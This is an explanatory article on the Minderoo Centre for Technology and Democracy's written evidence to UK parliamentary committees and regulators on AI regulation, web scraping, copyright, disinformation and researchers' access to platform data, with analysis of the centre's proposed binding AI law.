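# The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's evidence to UK inquiries on artificial intelligence

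## The centre, its submissions and the UK's approach to AI regulation

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies how digital technology affects politics, work and the environment, and how governments should regulate it. Since 2021 it has sent written evidence on artificial intelligence (AI) and online technology to UK parliamentary committees, government departments and regulators. In 2023 the government was settling on a system in which existing regulators would apply non-binding principles. The centre made its two main submissions on AI that year, and asked for a binding law instead.

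That argument is still going on. In the House of Lords on 4 June 2026, the Labour peer Baroness Alexander of Cleveden predicted AI rules covering every sector: "Cross-sectoral regulation will come. The question is simply: when?" (Hansard, 2026).

### The centre and its people

The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy formally opened in September 2021 with funding from the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian philanthropy of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest. Its *Annual report 2021-2022* describes it as the first in an international network of research centres funded by the foundation. It was first based at CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. It had eight staff and four themes: public understanding of technology, work, the environment and trust. John Naughton, the Observer's technology columnist, chaired its advisory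 board.

By March 2024 the centre had ten core staff, thirty affiliated researchers and a wider set of funders. Its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024) lists projects with UK Research and Innovation (the main public funder of British research), the International Committee of the Red Cross and a European consortium building tools against disinformation. Besides answering calls for evidence, the centre ran the secretariat for the expert committee that advised the lawyers drafting the Trades Union Congress's bill to protect workers from misuse of AI.

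The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy calls itself independent and is open about its view of the technology industry. In December 2026, it warned on its home page that the "uncontrolled accumulation of power by technology companies" threatens democracy and the natural environment. Its evidence comes from academic researchers who start from that view.

Gina Neff, a sociologist, has led the centre since its launch and is its executive director. She came from the Oxford Internet Institute, as the centre announced in *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre* (2021). According to the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership's *Professor Gina Neff*, she is also Professor of Responsible AI at Queen Mary University of London and deputy chief executive of Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme.

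Ann Kristin Glenster prepared both of the main AI submissions as the centre's senior policy adviser on technology governance and law. According to *External speaker*, a speaker profile from the Cambridge education initiative DEFI, Glenster has since become a professor at CRASSH and executive director of the Glenlead Centre, a consortium of independent researchers.

On 20 July 2026 the centre joined the Cambridge Institute for Sustainability Leadership, which works mainly with businesses. In *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together* (2026), the institute announced a new three-year gift of £3 million from the Minderoo Foundation to continue the centre's research. The institute says the partnership is meant to help businesses through the "AI transition", while the gift is for research to inform policymaking and strengthen democratic institutions. It is too early to know whether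 the move will change what the centre asks of government.

### How written evidence works

A select committee is a group of MPs or peers that investigates a subject, takes evidence and publishes recommendations. It cannot make law, and ministers can reject its recommendations. The most important one here is the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (the Science Committee), which was renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in 2023. It examines the spending, administration and policy of the department responsible for AI.

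Its inquiry into the governance of AI illustrates the usual sequence. The dates below come from UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

1. The committee opens an inquiry and publishes a list of questions with a deadline. This one opened on 20 October 2022.
2. Anyone may answer, and nobody has to answer everything. In *How can the use and governance of artificial intelligence be more transparent?* (2023), the centre announced that its evidence took up three questions: how to make AI more transparent and explainable to the public, whether people have adequate ways to challenge its use, and how well current arrangements work.
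3. The committee normally publishes the evidence it accepts, under a reference number. Responsible AI UK's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, sent to a different committee, carries the number RAI0049: the letters identify the inquiry and the digits the submission.
4. The committee questions some witnesses in person and then writes its report. Sending a document does not earn anyone an invitation, and the committee need not cite what it receives. The Science Committee published an interim report on 31 August 2023.
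5. The government replies, by convention within two months. The committee published this reply on 16 November 2023, eleven weeks after the report. The committee had also sent the Secretary of State a letter dated 10 November, and the Secretary of State answered on 24 November. The committee's final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), followed on 28 May 2024.

Nineteen months passed between the first questions and the last report. The centre submitted its evidence near the beginning, before the government published its plan for AI regulation and before most of the hearings.

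*Written evidence for the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy* (Glenster, Felsberger and Neff, 2024), the centre's evidence on threats to democracy, opened with a one-page list of points and then used the committee's questions as headings. (Stefanie Felsberger was a research associate at the centre.) They were also free to narrow the questions. When asked where the threats to British democracy come from, they replied that a full answer was beyond their scope and wrote about the damage that a hostile online environment does to trust.

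That inquiry ended without a report, so the government had no formal recommendations to answer. The committee, which draws members from both Houses, had begun it because more than seventy countries were holding elections in 2024, as it explained in *JCNSS launches inquiry on Defending Democracy with UK election expected this year* (2024). The Prime Minister called a general election on 22 May, and two days later the committee published a letter to the Prime Minister. UK Parliament's *Defending Democracy* (2024) lists no other publication from the inquiry.

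Sometimes a committee approaches the centre first. By the centre's account, Damian Collins, the MP who chaired the joint committee on the draft Online Safety Bill, and the committee's clerk asked it in autumn 2021 to help with a workshop on safety-by-design, the idea that companies should find and reduce risks while they are designing a system, before it causes harm. Thirty-two people from the committee, government, the communications regulator Ofcom, companies, universities and civil society met for two hours that October. The centre then submitted a report as written evidence. This put it in a much better position than an ordinary respondent, because the people who would write the recommendations had already attended the workshop.

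### How a consultation differs

A department or regulator that runs a consultation usually makes the decision itself. It publishes a proposal, collects responses and announces what it will do. No committee takes up a respondent's point and presses ministers for an answer. English courts require public bodies to consult while a proposal can still change and to consider responses conscientiously, but those bodies do not have to do what respondents ask.

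On 17 December 2024, the Intellectual Property Office and two government departments asked how copyright law should treat AI developers' use of creative work. The centre responded with *Written Evidence* that drew on its workshop with more than twenty academics and people from the creative industries. The UK Government later concluded in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that there was no consensus on how to meet its aims, and it held back from changing the law.

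In 2024 the centre also responded to a consultation by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that enforces data protection law. The consultation covered "consent or pay", the practice of letting people use a website free if they accept personalised advertising and charging them if they refuse. *Written Evidence to the ICO on the 'Consent or Pay' Model* (Glenster, 2024) is a version of the response updated five days after the deadline, because the European Data Protection Board had adopted an opinion on the same practice the day the consultation closed. The ICO published its copy without Glenster's name.

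Ofcom's call for evidence on researchers' access to platform data, which ran from October 2024 to January 2025, falls between the two procedures. The Online Safety Act required Ofcom to report on the subject, and *Researchers’ access to information from regulated online services* set out several policy options but left the design of any scheme to the government. In its submission, *Enabling Data-Driven Research for Evidence-Based Interventions*, the centre was therefore trying to persuade an adviser rather than the decision-maker.

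### The submissions

Between 2021 and early 2025 the centre made at least nine submissions to UK bodies on AI and online technology. One, the *Written Evidence* on harmful design, went to a Science Committee inquiry into social media, misinformation and algorithms that opened in November 2024 and reported in July 2025. Another, *Written evidence submitted to Office for Artificial Intelligence on AI regulation* (2023), responded to the government's AI white paper.

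| Date sent or announced | Recipient and subject | Authors | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill | The centre | Define harms clearly, make the regulator's powers clear, and involve marginalised groups in writing codes of conduct |
| 11 January 2023 | Science Committee, governance of AI | Glenster, for the centre | Adopt a binding statutory framework for the use of AI |
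| 27 June 2023 | Office for Artificial Intelligence, AI white paper | Glenster, for the centre | Make the white paper's principles mandatory in law and require safety-by-design |
| By March 2024 | ICO, web scraping for generative AI | The centre | Clarify the legal basis for large-scale web scraping |
| 22 March 2024 | Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, defending democracy | Glenster and colleagues | Counter disinformation by social and technical means together, and require platforms to give researchers access to data |
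| 22 April 2024 | ICO, "consent or pay" | Glenster | Ban the model |
| During the 2024–25 inquiry | Science Committee, social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms | The centre | Tackle harms across whole networks and build a better data access framework |
| October 2024 to January 2025 | Ofcom, researchers' access to information | The centre | Create a new framework for access in the public interest |
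| February 2025 | Intellectual Property Office and two departments, copyright and AI | The centre | Response to accompany the centre's report *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries* |

Four of the nine submissions went to parliamentary committees and five to government or regulators. The centre's most persistent request, made in at least four submissions, was for independent researchers to have better access to data, a long-standing concern of academics. The request is partly on its own behalf, but the centre argues that without such access nobody outside the companies can check claims about online harm.

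Two later submissions to the Joint Committee on Human Rights are easy to mistake for the centre's work. LOGOS, another group at CRASSH, submitted *AI and Human Rights*, and Responsible AI UK, which Neff helps to run, submitted the evidence numbered RAI0049.

### The AI white paper

The government set out its plan on 29 March 2023 in a policy document called "A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", the AI white paper. It proposed no new regulator and, to begin with, no new law. Existing regulators, such as the ICO for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for banks, would apply five principles within their own fields:

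- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably and safely throughout their life, and the people responsible should keep identifying and managing the risks.
- Transparency and explainability: organisations should tell people when and how they use AI, and be able to explain its decisions to a degree that fits the risk.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights, discriminate unfairly or create unfair market outcomes.
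- Accountability and governance: someone should oversee each system, with clear lines of responsibility.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to dispute a harmful decision or outcome.

If a bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, the Financial Conduct Authority would consider what fairness means in lending, the Information Commissioner's Office would look at how the bank used the applicant's data, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission might take an interest if the system turned down one ethnic group more often. Each would rely on powers it already had. The government defended this approach by arguing that the risk depends on how AI is used, that sector regulators understand those uses best, and that an early law could burden small firms and soon be out of date.

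The weakness of this approach is that regulators have different powers and budgets, and some uses of AI are not clearly covered by any of them. The government's response was to propose "central functions", teams in government that would monitor risks across the economy, check whether the framework was working, track new developments and help regulators act consistently. These teams would coordinate the regulators but could not give them orders.

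The principles would have no legal force at first. The government expected to require regulators to have regard to them later, "when parliamentary time allows". Under such a duty, a regulator must take the principles into account but need not reach any particular result. For example, it could comply by considering fairness and deciding, with reasons it could show, that another aim mattered more. The duty would apply only to regulators, so it would not by itself oblige companies building or using AI to do anything. The government said it would not introduce the duty if monitoring showed that the voluntary system worked well enough.

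In a June 2023 response, Glenster rejected that duty as the basis for regulation. The centre wanted the principles written into law, with obligations on the organisations that develop and use AI.

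## The AI law the centre proposed

In January 2023 the centre asked for a "comprehensive binding statutory governance framework" for AI. The government had published only an outline of its plans by then, and BCS, the professional body for computing, treated that outline as the main subject of the Science Committee's inquiry (BCS, 2022). By June the government had published its white paper, and the centre could respond to that.

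Both sets of recommendations are short, and they leave open much that a draft bill would have to settle.

### Who would owe what to whom

In January the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy placed most of its proposed duties on "users of AI technologies", by which it evidently meant organisations that use AI, such as councils or insurers, rather than the people whose applications they process. In June the centre extended the duties to organisations that develop AI.

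| Duty | Submission | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how AI uses data and how it may affect people, including their privacy and civil liberties | January | Users of AI | Regulators |
| Explain the use of personal data and the possible effects of AI | January | Users of AI | Individuals |
| Minimise data, and anonymise or pseudonymise it whenever possible | January | Not specified | Not specified |
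| Answer complaints, and pay any fine or compensation | January | Users of AI | Individuals and the ombudsman |
| Meet transparency and explainability standards | June | Developers and users of AI | Not specified |
| Publish risk assessments | June | Developers and users of AI | The public |
| Follow a safety-by-design approach | June | Not specified | Not specified |

The January evidence also asked for a statutory code securing researchers' access to data.

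Nobody could enforce these duties without a binding statute, but the recommendations don't define AI. A wide definition would cover a spreadsheet formula that ranks job applicants, while a narrow one would let a firm avoid the law by switching to an older statistical method. It is also unclear whether existing regulators would enforce the law or whether the centre wanted a new regulator.

The centre was right to separate explanations to regulators from explanations to individuals, because the two groups need different information. A regulator checking a lender can use technical detail about the training data and about how often the system wrongly rejects people from different groups. An applicant mostly wants to know what counted against them, and the proposed duty does not clearly require organisations to tell them. It covers the use of personal data and AI's possible effects, so an organisation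 could arguably comply by issuing a general notice, without telling any applicant why it rejected them. The recommendations also leave open which regulator should receive an explanation, whether organisations must volunteer it, and how much they could withhold as a trade secret.

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more data than a task needs. Anonymising data means altering it until nobody can reasonably identify the people in it. Pseudonymising means replacing names with codes that someone holding the key can reverse. UK data protection law already requires organisations to minimise personal data, and the ICO enforces that rule, so the centre's law would mainly add an instruction to anonymise or pseudonymise "whenever possible". This could work against the centre's other aims. A company that deletes its applicants' ethnicity data cannot easily check whether its system rejects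 one group more often, and once it has anonymised its records it may not be able to tell why it refused a particular person. The law would need an exception for testing and complaints.

Requiring organisations to publish risk assessments would go further beyond existing law. They must already assess high-risk uses of personal data, but they generally don't have to publish the results. Publication would let outsiders compare what a company predicted with what happened. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Safety by Design Workshop Report* (2021) describes different views of disclosure from two people at the dating company Match Group, who spoke at the centre's 2021 workshop on online safety. Johnathon Purcell favoured transparency reports because they give companies a reason to fix problems before outsiders look. Tracey Breeden warned that disclosing too much would help malicious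 actors. Both points apply to AI. The centre's 2023 recommendations set no threshold of size or risk for publishing an assessment, and no procedure for checking that it is honest.

The most ambitious part of the January scheme is its complaint procedure, under which an ombudsman could both fine users of AI and award compensation to individuals. An ombudsman is an independent official or body that settles individuals' complaints against organisations, usually free of charge. In Britain, the powers to fine and to award compensation usually belong to separate institutions. The Financial Ombudsman Service can make a bank compensate a customer but cannot fine it; the Financial Conduct Authority does that. The ICO can fine a company for breaking data protection law, but the victim has to go to court for compensation.

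Combining the powers would spare people from working out which body to approach and from paying for a lawsuit. But a company facing a large fine would reasonably expect more procedural protection than an informal complaint scheme offers, and the recommendations contain nothing about appeals or an upper limit on fines. They also don't specify whether a complainant must show that the organisation broke a specific duty or only that its decision was unfair. Requiring only an unfair decision would create a much larger liability.

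The main points of the June response do not include the ombudsman, compensation or data minimisation. The centre may have been answering different questions, and there is no sign that it had abandoned these proposals, but its emphasis moved from remedying bad decisions towards preventing them. Adding developers also fixed a gap in the January scheme, because an organisation that buys an AI system often cannot explain or repair it without the company that built it.

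### Safety-by-design and the duty to have regard

The centre wanted mandatory safety-by-design instead of the government's proposed duty to have regard. Safety-by-design would bind companies that build AI systems, while the government's duty would fall on regulators and might make no noticeable difference to those companies.

Parliament could impose both duties, one on regulators and the other on companies, so the centre's position makes more sense as an objection to stopping at the weaker duty. A duty to have regard is about as flexible as a legal duty can be, and in 2021 the centre had told the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill that flexibility undermines accountability: "Enforcing a legal standard which is flexible is near impossible."

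The centre's work on safety-by-design began with the same 2021 evidence, which is much more cautious about the idea than the 2023 response. The draft bill did not define the term. Glenster, who wrote up the workshop, suggested that it might draw on "privacy by design" in data protection, on product safety rules and on the precautionary principle in environmental law, under which companies must foresee and prevent harm. Paul Gaskell, a government official working on the bill, described it more practically as how platforms would carry out their duty of care, which included a duty to assess risks. The centre's recommendations included testing products for potential harms before and after launch.

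The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy warned that, while harm remained undefined, a standard for safety-by-design was "nearly impossible to articulate in primary legislation". Mary Aiken, a professor of forensic cyberpsychology, asked how anyone would prove harm and its cause in court. These problems are worse for AI because an AI law would have to cover lending, recruitment, medical diagnosis and much else, whereas the Online Safety Bill dealt with online services. Some of those AI systems are designed to turn some people down, so a refusal cannot count as a harm in itself.

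The June recommendations do not define harm either. Perhaps the centre expected the five principles to serve as a definition, so that companies would design against unfairness or a lack of redress. That would explain why it wanted the principles to be specific as well as mandatory, but someone would still have to write the detailed requirements.

Another warning the centre gave in 2021 supports the government's side of the argument. The centre feared that the precautionary principle, combined with an undefined idea of harm, would make platforms remove legitimate speech to avoid penalties. A lender facing fines for harm it failed to foresee has a similar incentive. It might drop a system that is fairer than its human staff because using staff carries less legal risk. The centre's 2023 recommendations do not address this.

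A duty of care seems the best answer to the centre's doubts from 2021. Carnegie UK (2023), the charity that developed the approach behind the Online Safety Bill, reminded the government in its own response to the white paper that the model focuses on systems and processes and has a regulator to enforce it. The regulator can examine whether a company assessed and managed its risks properly without first proving that a particular person came to harm. The Online Safety Act, which became law in October 2023, works similarly. It aims to make services "safe by design" and leaves much of the detail to risk assessments and Ofcom's codes. However, this approach leaves many of the hard definitions to a regulator, which the centre had also worried about.

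### Human-centric principles and central functions

The centre also wanted the principles to be "human-centric", with clear guidance on how human-centric values should govern the framework. This most naturally means that regulators should put people's interests first when interpreting the principles, even when those interests conflict with a company's efficiency. The January evidence suggests that the centre had in mind privacy, civil liberties and democratic values, including equitable justice. In January, though, it had spoken of a balance between stakeholders. Having human-centric values govern the framework goes further than that, so the centre's position may have hardened slightly.

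In 2021 the centre had criticised phrases such as "responsible innovation" and "human and environmental flourishing" as suitable for policy but not for law-making, because they would be empty in law without further explanation. "Human-centric" has the same weakness. The request for guidance partly addresses this, but guidance is usually weaker than the binding law the centre was asking for.

The centre asked for the central functions to have clear mandates and resources. The teams could not give regulators orders, so their influence would depend heavily on their instructions from ministers and their staff numbers. A clear mandate could settle, for example, whether they may demand information from a regulator and who acts when two regulators each think a problem is the other's responsibility. The recommendations do not go into that detail.

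Later evidence supports the concern about resources, at least for the regulators that these teams would coordinate. Mary-Ann Stephenson, chair of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told MPs and peers that the commission's budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut, as Computer Weekly reported. Better coordination will not help much if the regulators cannot afford to act. A bill first introduced in 2023 by the peer Lord Holmes goes further on coordination than the centre did. In *The case for an AI Bill*, Holmes (2026) proposed a statutory AI Authority to coordinate regulators, identify gaps and monitor systemic risks.

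The centre wanted the government's monitoring to include evidence from civil society and academia as well as industry. Companies know their own systems best but have the least reason to publicise failures, and official complaint figures miss people who never learn that a machine assessed them. An advice charity may be the first to notice a pattern of failures. In its response to the white paper, Connected by Data (2023) asked more broadly for a wide range of perspectives, both in setting the principles and in putting them into practice.

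As an academic body, the centre stood to gain influence from its own proposal. It says that Neff took part in a two-stage civil society consultation on the white paper with the Secretary of State and officials in January 2024, but an invitation from ministers is weaker than a standing requirement to use outside evidence. In 2021 the centre had also cautioned against "outsourcing" democratic functions to organisations that do not answer to voters. Asking charities and academics for evidence is consistent with that warning, but letting them write the rules would not be.

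### An illustration: a refused car hire

In this invented case, a woman tries to hire a car so she can start a new job. The hire company uses an automated fraud check bought from a software firm. The check gives her a high risk score because she has moved house twice in a year, and the company's website refuses the booking.

Under the white paper's principles, the company should tell her that it uses AI, be able to explain the refusal and give her a way to dispute it, but the principles do not bind the company. Regulators are meant to apply them, and car hire has no dedicated regulator comparable to the Financial Conduct Authority. Under data protection law, which predates the white paper, she can ask for the data the company holds about her. If a machine alone made the decision and the effect on her was serious enough, she can also ask for a person to reconsider it, though it is arguable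 whether being refused a hire car is serious enough. She can complain to the ICO, but it cannot award her compensation.

A duty to have regard would oblige the ICO to consider fairness and redress in its work, but the ICO could fulfil this duty without taking up an individual's case. The central functions might eventually identify a pattern if enough similar complaints were received.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since weakened her legal position in one respect by relaxing the restrictions on fully automated decisions, although people can still contest a significant decision and ask for human involvement. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary hearing that the Act had "decimated" people's protections, as Computer Weekly reported.

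If Parliament combined the January and June recommendations in one Act, the centre's scheme would start earlier, with the software firm and the hire company each publishing a risk assessment. A competent assessment would cover how often the check mistakes people who move frequently for fraudsters. Safety-by-design should then lead the companies to change the model or send doubtful cases to staff. If they did neither and the website refused her, the hire company would owe her an explanation. She could complain to the ombudsman without knowing which regulator covers car hire, and the ombudsman could compensate her for lost wages and fine the company.

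She would be better off, though by less than it first appears. The explanation she was given might be only general. The recommendations do not give the ombudsman power to overturn the refusal or order a correction to the system. The proposed power to fine covers only users of AI, so the software firm that made the mistake might pay nothing unless the Act gave someone else the power to enforce the firm's duties.

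### The dispute over a statute

The government argued that non-statutory principles would be quicker to introduce, more flexible and less burdensome for business. Its argument about speed was the strongest, because regulators could start applying the principles at once. The European Commission had proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, but negotiators were still working on the final text when the Science Committee published its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023). The committee noted reports that the Act might not be fully in force until 2026.

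The centre's recommendations would not be a faster way to regulate AI. But the government could have published the principles in 2023 while preparing a law, and starting quickly is less useful if no enforceable rules follow. In February 2024 the government itself argued for future binding requirements on developers of highly capable general-purpose models, so it did not consider all AI legislation premature in principle.

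The centre has a better answer on flexibility, because a statute does not have to be rigid. In evidence to the Science Committee, Katherine Holden of the trade body techUK criticised the EU's approach for relying on a static list of high-risk uses. The centre proposed putting principles into law, which does not require such a list. At the 2021 workshop Baroness Kidron, a member of the joint committee, had insisted that flexibility be based in statute. Parliament can fix the duty while a regulator updates the detail. Holmes also describes the AI bill as principles-based, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible, principles-based regulator for the most advanced AI.

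By the centre's reasoning, flexible standards are very hard to enforce. More specific principles would be easier to enforce but would go out of date sooner. The centre asked for specific principles but did not say how Parliament should keep them current.

The proposal's main weakness was the burden it would place on businesses. The centre's recommendations contain no exemption for small firms and no estimate of cost. Read literally, they would require a café to publish a risk assessment before using an AI tool to plan staff shifts. The January evidence did call for "proportionate" use of AI, and a drafter could build on that by limiting the heavier duties to decisions that seriously affect people. The government's approach also burdens businesses, since a firm may face several regulators that interpret the same principle differently. The information company RELX told the Science Committee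 that it wanted regulators to coordinate their AI guidance through an existing forum.

Supporters of the white paper could also argue that the law already covers AI. One witness told a UK parliamentary committee that existing laws assign responsibility in the same way whether an organisation uses AI or an older statistical method. On this view, the main task is to build the capability to apply those laws. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who was then interim chair of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, also supported prioritising existing regulators while watching for new problems.

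This argument holds where a suitable law exists and people can use it. The Equality Act, for example, applies to a discriminatory algorithm much as it does to a discriminatory clerk. But people who cannot find out how a system treated them will struggle to bring a claim under any law. The centre's proposals would help most in these cases. A narrower Act covering explanations, published assessments for high-risk uses and a cheap route to compensation could provide much of the same help at a lower cost.

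## Evidence on training data, disinformation and access for researchers

The AI law the centre proposed in 2023 dealt mainly with organisations that build or use AI systems. Several of the centre's other submissions covered the material that developers train those systems on and the platforms where false or abusive content spreads.

### Personal data in training sets

Generative AI models, which produce text, images or sound, learn from very large collections of material. Developers gather much of it by web scraping, in which a program visits web pages and copies their contents, including names, photographs and things people have written about themselves and each other.

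Anyone who decides how to use personal data in the UK needs one of six justifications, or legal bases, that data protection law accepts. Five cover fairly specific situations: the person consents, a contract or another law requires the use, someone's life depends on it, or an official task calls for it. The sixth, "legitimate interests", is more flexible and does not require consent. A developer relying on it has to show that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the interests of the people concerned do not override its own.

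In early 2024 the ICO consulted on its view that legitimate interests could justify scraping in some circumstances. Glenster (2024), in *ICO generative AI consultation*, accepted the general approach but asked how it could apply to special category data. This is personal data about matters such as health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sex life, and the law sets extra conditions for using it. Glenster argued that developers would need explicit consent, because none of the exceptions fits AI training. A web crawler is unlikely to distinguish a post about someone's illness from other posts. Glenster doubted that developers could rely on legitimate interests for web scraping at all unless they could separate special category data from other data as they collected it.

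That would make most large-scale scraping unlawful, a surprising conclusion for a submission that did not disagree with the ICO. It probably goes too far, because one exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves, and a developer could argue that someone who blogs about their own diabetes has done that. But the exception would not cover a neighbour's post about that person's diabetes, and a crawler cannot distinguish between the two posts either. The ICO needed to answer the question even if Glenster overstated the case.

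Glenster also considered what people can reasonably expect, which is part of the balancing test. Suppose a runner agreed in 2012 to let a club publish race results online. The runner probably did not expect an AI company to copy them. The runner can withdraw consent from the club, but the club cannot recall the copies. Glenster conceded that the law has a gap here, because the club's legal basis does not extend to scraping, but it is the AI company that scrapes the results, not the club.

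The submission's best evidence concerns the duty to tell people that an organisation is using their data. In March 2019 the Polish data protection regulator fined a company €220,000 for failing to inform the public properly after scraping 7.6 million public records. The regulator decided that the notice on the company's website was not enough. The law excuses organisations from informing people if that would take disproportionate effort, so Glenster asked the ICO how it would judge this. A developer that scrapes much of the web has far more people to inform than the Polish company did, and often no way of contacting them.

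Glenster anticipated the defence that training data counts as pseudonymised because only machines read it. This defence would not help developers much, because pseudonymising data reduces the risk to people but does not remove the organisation's legal duties.

According to the ICO's *The lawful basis for web scraping to train generative AI models*, 77 organisations and 16 members of the public replied, and 19 of the 31 who used its survey agreed with its initial analysis. The law firm EM Law (2026) says the ICO now considers legitimate interests the only workable basis, because developers have no direct relationship with the people whose data they take, and does not accept a vague aim such as advancing technology as a sufficient purpose. This answers Glenster's question about when a different basis might be appropriate. It also makes the question about special category data more important,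 since developers have no alternative basis.

### Copyright

Much of what AI developers scrape is copyrighted work, such as books, photographs and songs. In its 2024–25 consultation, the government proposed a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material. Under the proposal, AI developers could use copyrighted works unless the owners opted out.

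The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy set out its position in a policy brief, *AI, Copyright, and Productivity in the Creative Industries*, which accompanied its *UK Government Consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. In the brief, Glenster, Hampton and colleagues (2025) urged the government not to introduce a copyright exception for AI training, with or without an opt-out, until there has been a robust economic analysis of the effect on the creative industries.

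The Minderoo Centre read UK law as already prohibiting developers from scraping copyrighted works without permission to train commercial models, because the current exception for data mining covers only research. It acknowledged that American law is more permissive and that American companies dominate AI, so US court decisions are likely to influence Britain.

Their objections to the opt-out are mostly practical. An illustrator could reserve the rights on her own website but cannot control a client's site that displays the same drawing. Small creators may not know how to opt out, and nobody has a reliable technical method for making scrapers comply. It is also unclear how anyone would identify, pay for or erase work already in a training set. Copyright normally arises automatically, but an opt-out would require owners to act to keep part of it.

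The brief favoured licensing with fair payment, and a legal duty on developers to disclose where their training data came from. Disclosure looks like the more useful proposal because copyright owners would need it under almost any copyright rule. Without it, they would struggle to prove that a company had copied their work or to check that the company had respected an opt-out.

The economic evidence is weaker. Glenster and colleagues compared the £124.6 billion that the creative industries contributed to the economy in 2022 with £3.7 billion from AI companies. But the official definition of the creative industries includes software and IT services, and the AI figure leaves out businesses that only use AI. They acknowledge in the brief that data on AI adoption in the creative industries and its effect on productivity are lacking. This is a good reason to do the research first, but it weakens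 the case for the warning that employment in creative content "may be decimated". The centre's November 2025 report on generative AI and novelists came later and was not part of its response.

### Disinformation

Disinformation is false or misleading information spread deliberately. Glenster, Felsberger and Neff (2024) warned in *Written Evidence Submitted to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy*, dated 22 March 2024, that generative AI would make disinformation cheaper to produce and easier to aim at particular people. They pointed to recent elections in Indonesia, Pakistan and India, where campaigners had used AI to improve politicians' images or to show dead politicians endorsing a campaign. Campaigners might mislead voters this way without meaning to, and chatbots could mislead them by inventing facts about candidates or voting.

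Fact-checkers did not have good enough tools to respond. Software for detecting AI-generated photographs and videos was too unreliable to show whether something was genuine. Fake audio was even harder to deal with, partly because people often share it on WhatsApp and Telegram, which researchers had studied less. According to the Minderoo Centre, it had some direct knowledge of this work because Felsberger had done fieldwork with a leading European fact-checking organisation for AI4TRUST, the centre's European project against disinformation.

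The centre also told the committee not to concentrate only on AI. "Cheap fakes", such as a cropped photograph, a slowed-down video or an old picture presented as new, require little skill. Glenster and colleagues said that people had shared cheap fakes much more than AI fakes, and that cheap fakes had done more documented harm. This was a useful corrective in early 2024, but the two reports they cited dated from 2019, before good image and voice generators were widely available, so the reports were a poor guide to what would happen next.

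The centre recommended a "socio-technical" response to disinformation, in which the government would combine technical tools with social measures because neither is sufficient alone. Media literacy lessons will not teach most people to recognise a good imitation of a voice, and labelling a video as AI-generated does not help viewers who don't trust the label. The centre therefore wanted better detection tools, secure funding for fact-checkers, support for independent media and voluntary codes of conduct for political parties. It also wanted platforms to improve human moderation and complaint handling, partly because disinformation campaigns often target women and minorities.

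The centre's most unusual suggestion was to use the sabotage offence in the National Security Act 2023 against disinformation organised by foreign powers. The offence covers damage to assets, which can include electronic information, and the centre argued that this includes information intended to influence an election. That reading is strained, because a fake video adds false information without obviously damaging any that already exists. The Act's separate offence of foreign interference covers misrepresentation intended to affect elections and would fit the problem much better.

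The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Harmful by Design*, sent to the Science Committee, focused more on how harm spreads than on particular kinds of content. It recommended that the government consider "networks of harm" and act on whole networks. In a harassment campaign, for example, two thousand people might each send a journalist one rude message. A moderator who checks the messages individually may find nothing to remove, even though the journalist has good reason to leave the platform. Someone examining the network could ask whether a group organised the messages and whether the platform's recommendations helped it recruit.

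False news spreads through networks too. After the Southport attack in July 2024, a website posing as a news channel published a false name for the attacker, and within an hour 270 accounts on X had referred to it, according to the UK Parliament. Removing the original article would have achieved little by then. But studying networks means monitoring who communicates with whom, which is more intrusive than checking a post, and a legitimate protest can look a lot like a coordinated attack.

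The centre also argued that companies' business models give them no incentive to deal with these problems. Most large platforms sell advertising, so they earn more when people spend longer on them, and a false story that makes people angry may hold their attention better than a correction. A company that dealt with the problems would have to pay for moderators and might lose revenue, while most of the harm falls on other people.

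The proposed remedy is less convincing. The centre wanted "creative approaches" in addition to stricter regulation, and offered two models: the Christchurch Call, a 2019 pledge by governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content online, and the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement by governments on AI safety. Both are voluntary, and a pledge is unlikely to change much by itself if reducing harm costs companies money. None of the three main recommendations would directly change how platforms earn money.

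### Access to platform data

The centre was already asking for researchers to have access to platform data before its main AI submissions. In May 2022 Neff signed an open letter from more than forty charities, campaigners and academics, which the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (2022) publicised. The Online Safety Bill had left open whether researchers should get this access. The letter asked the government to require Ofcom to issue guidance on how they could get it.

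In January 2023 the centre asked the Science Committee for a statutory code on access. The following month it signed another letter, after Twitter announced that it would end free access to its API, the interface that lets researchers' software collect posts. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Minderoo Centre supports campaign for #DataAccess in the Online Safety Bill* (2023) cited this as proof that a fairly open platform could withdraw access at any time. Twitter was charging researchers £33,000 a month, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Letter to UK Government*, and had told academics to delete data they already had. "It isn't about the money, it's about getting fair access," Neff told Tech Monitor.

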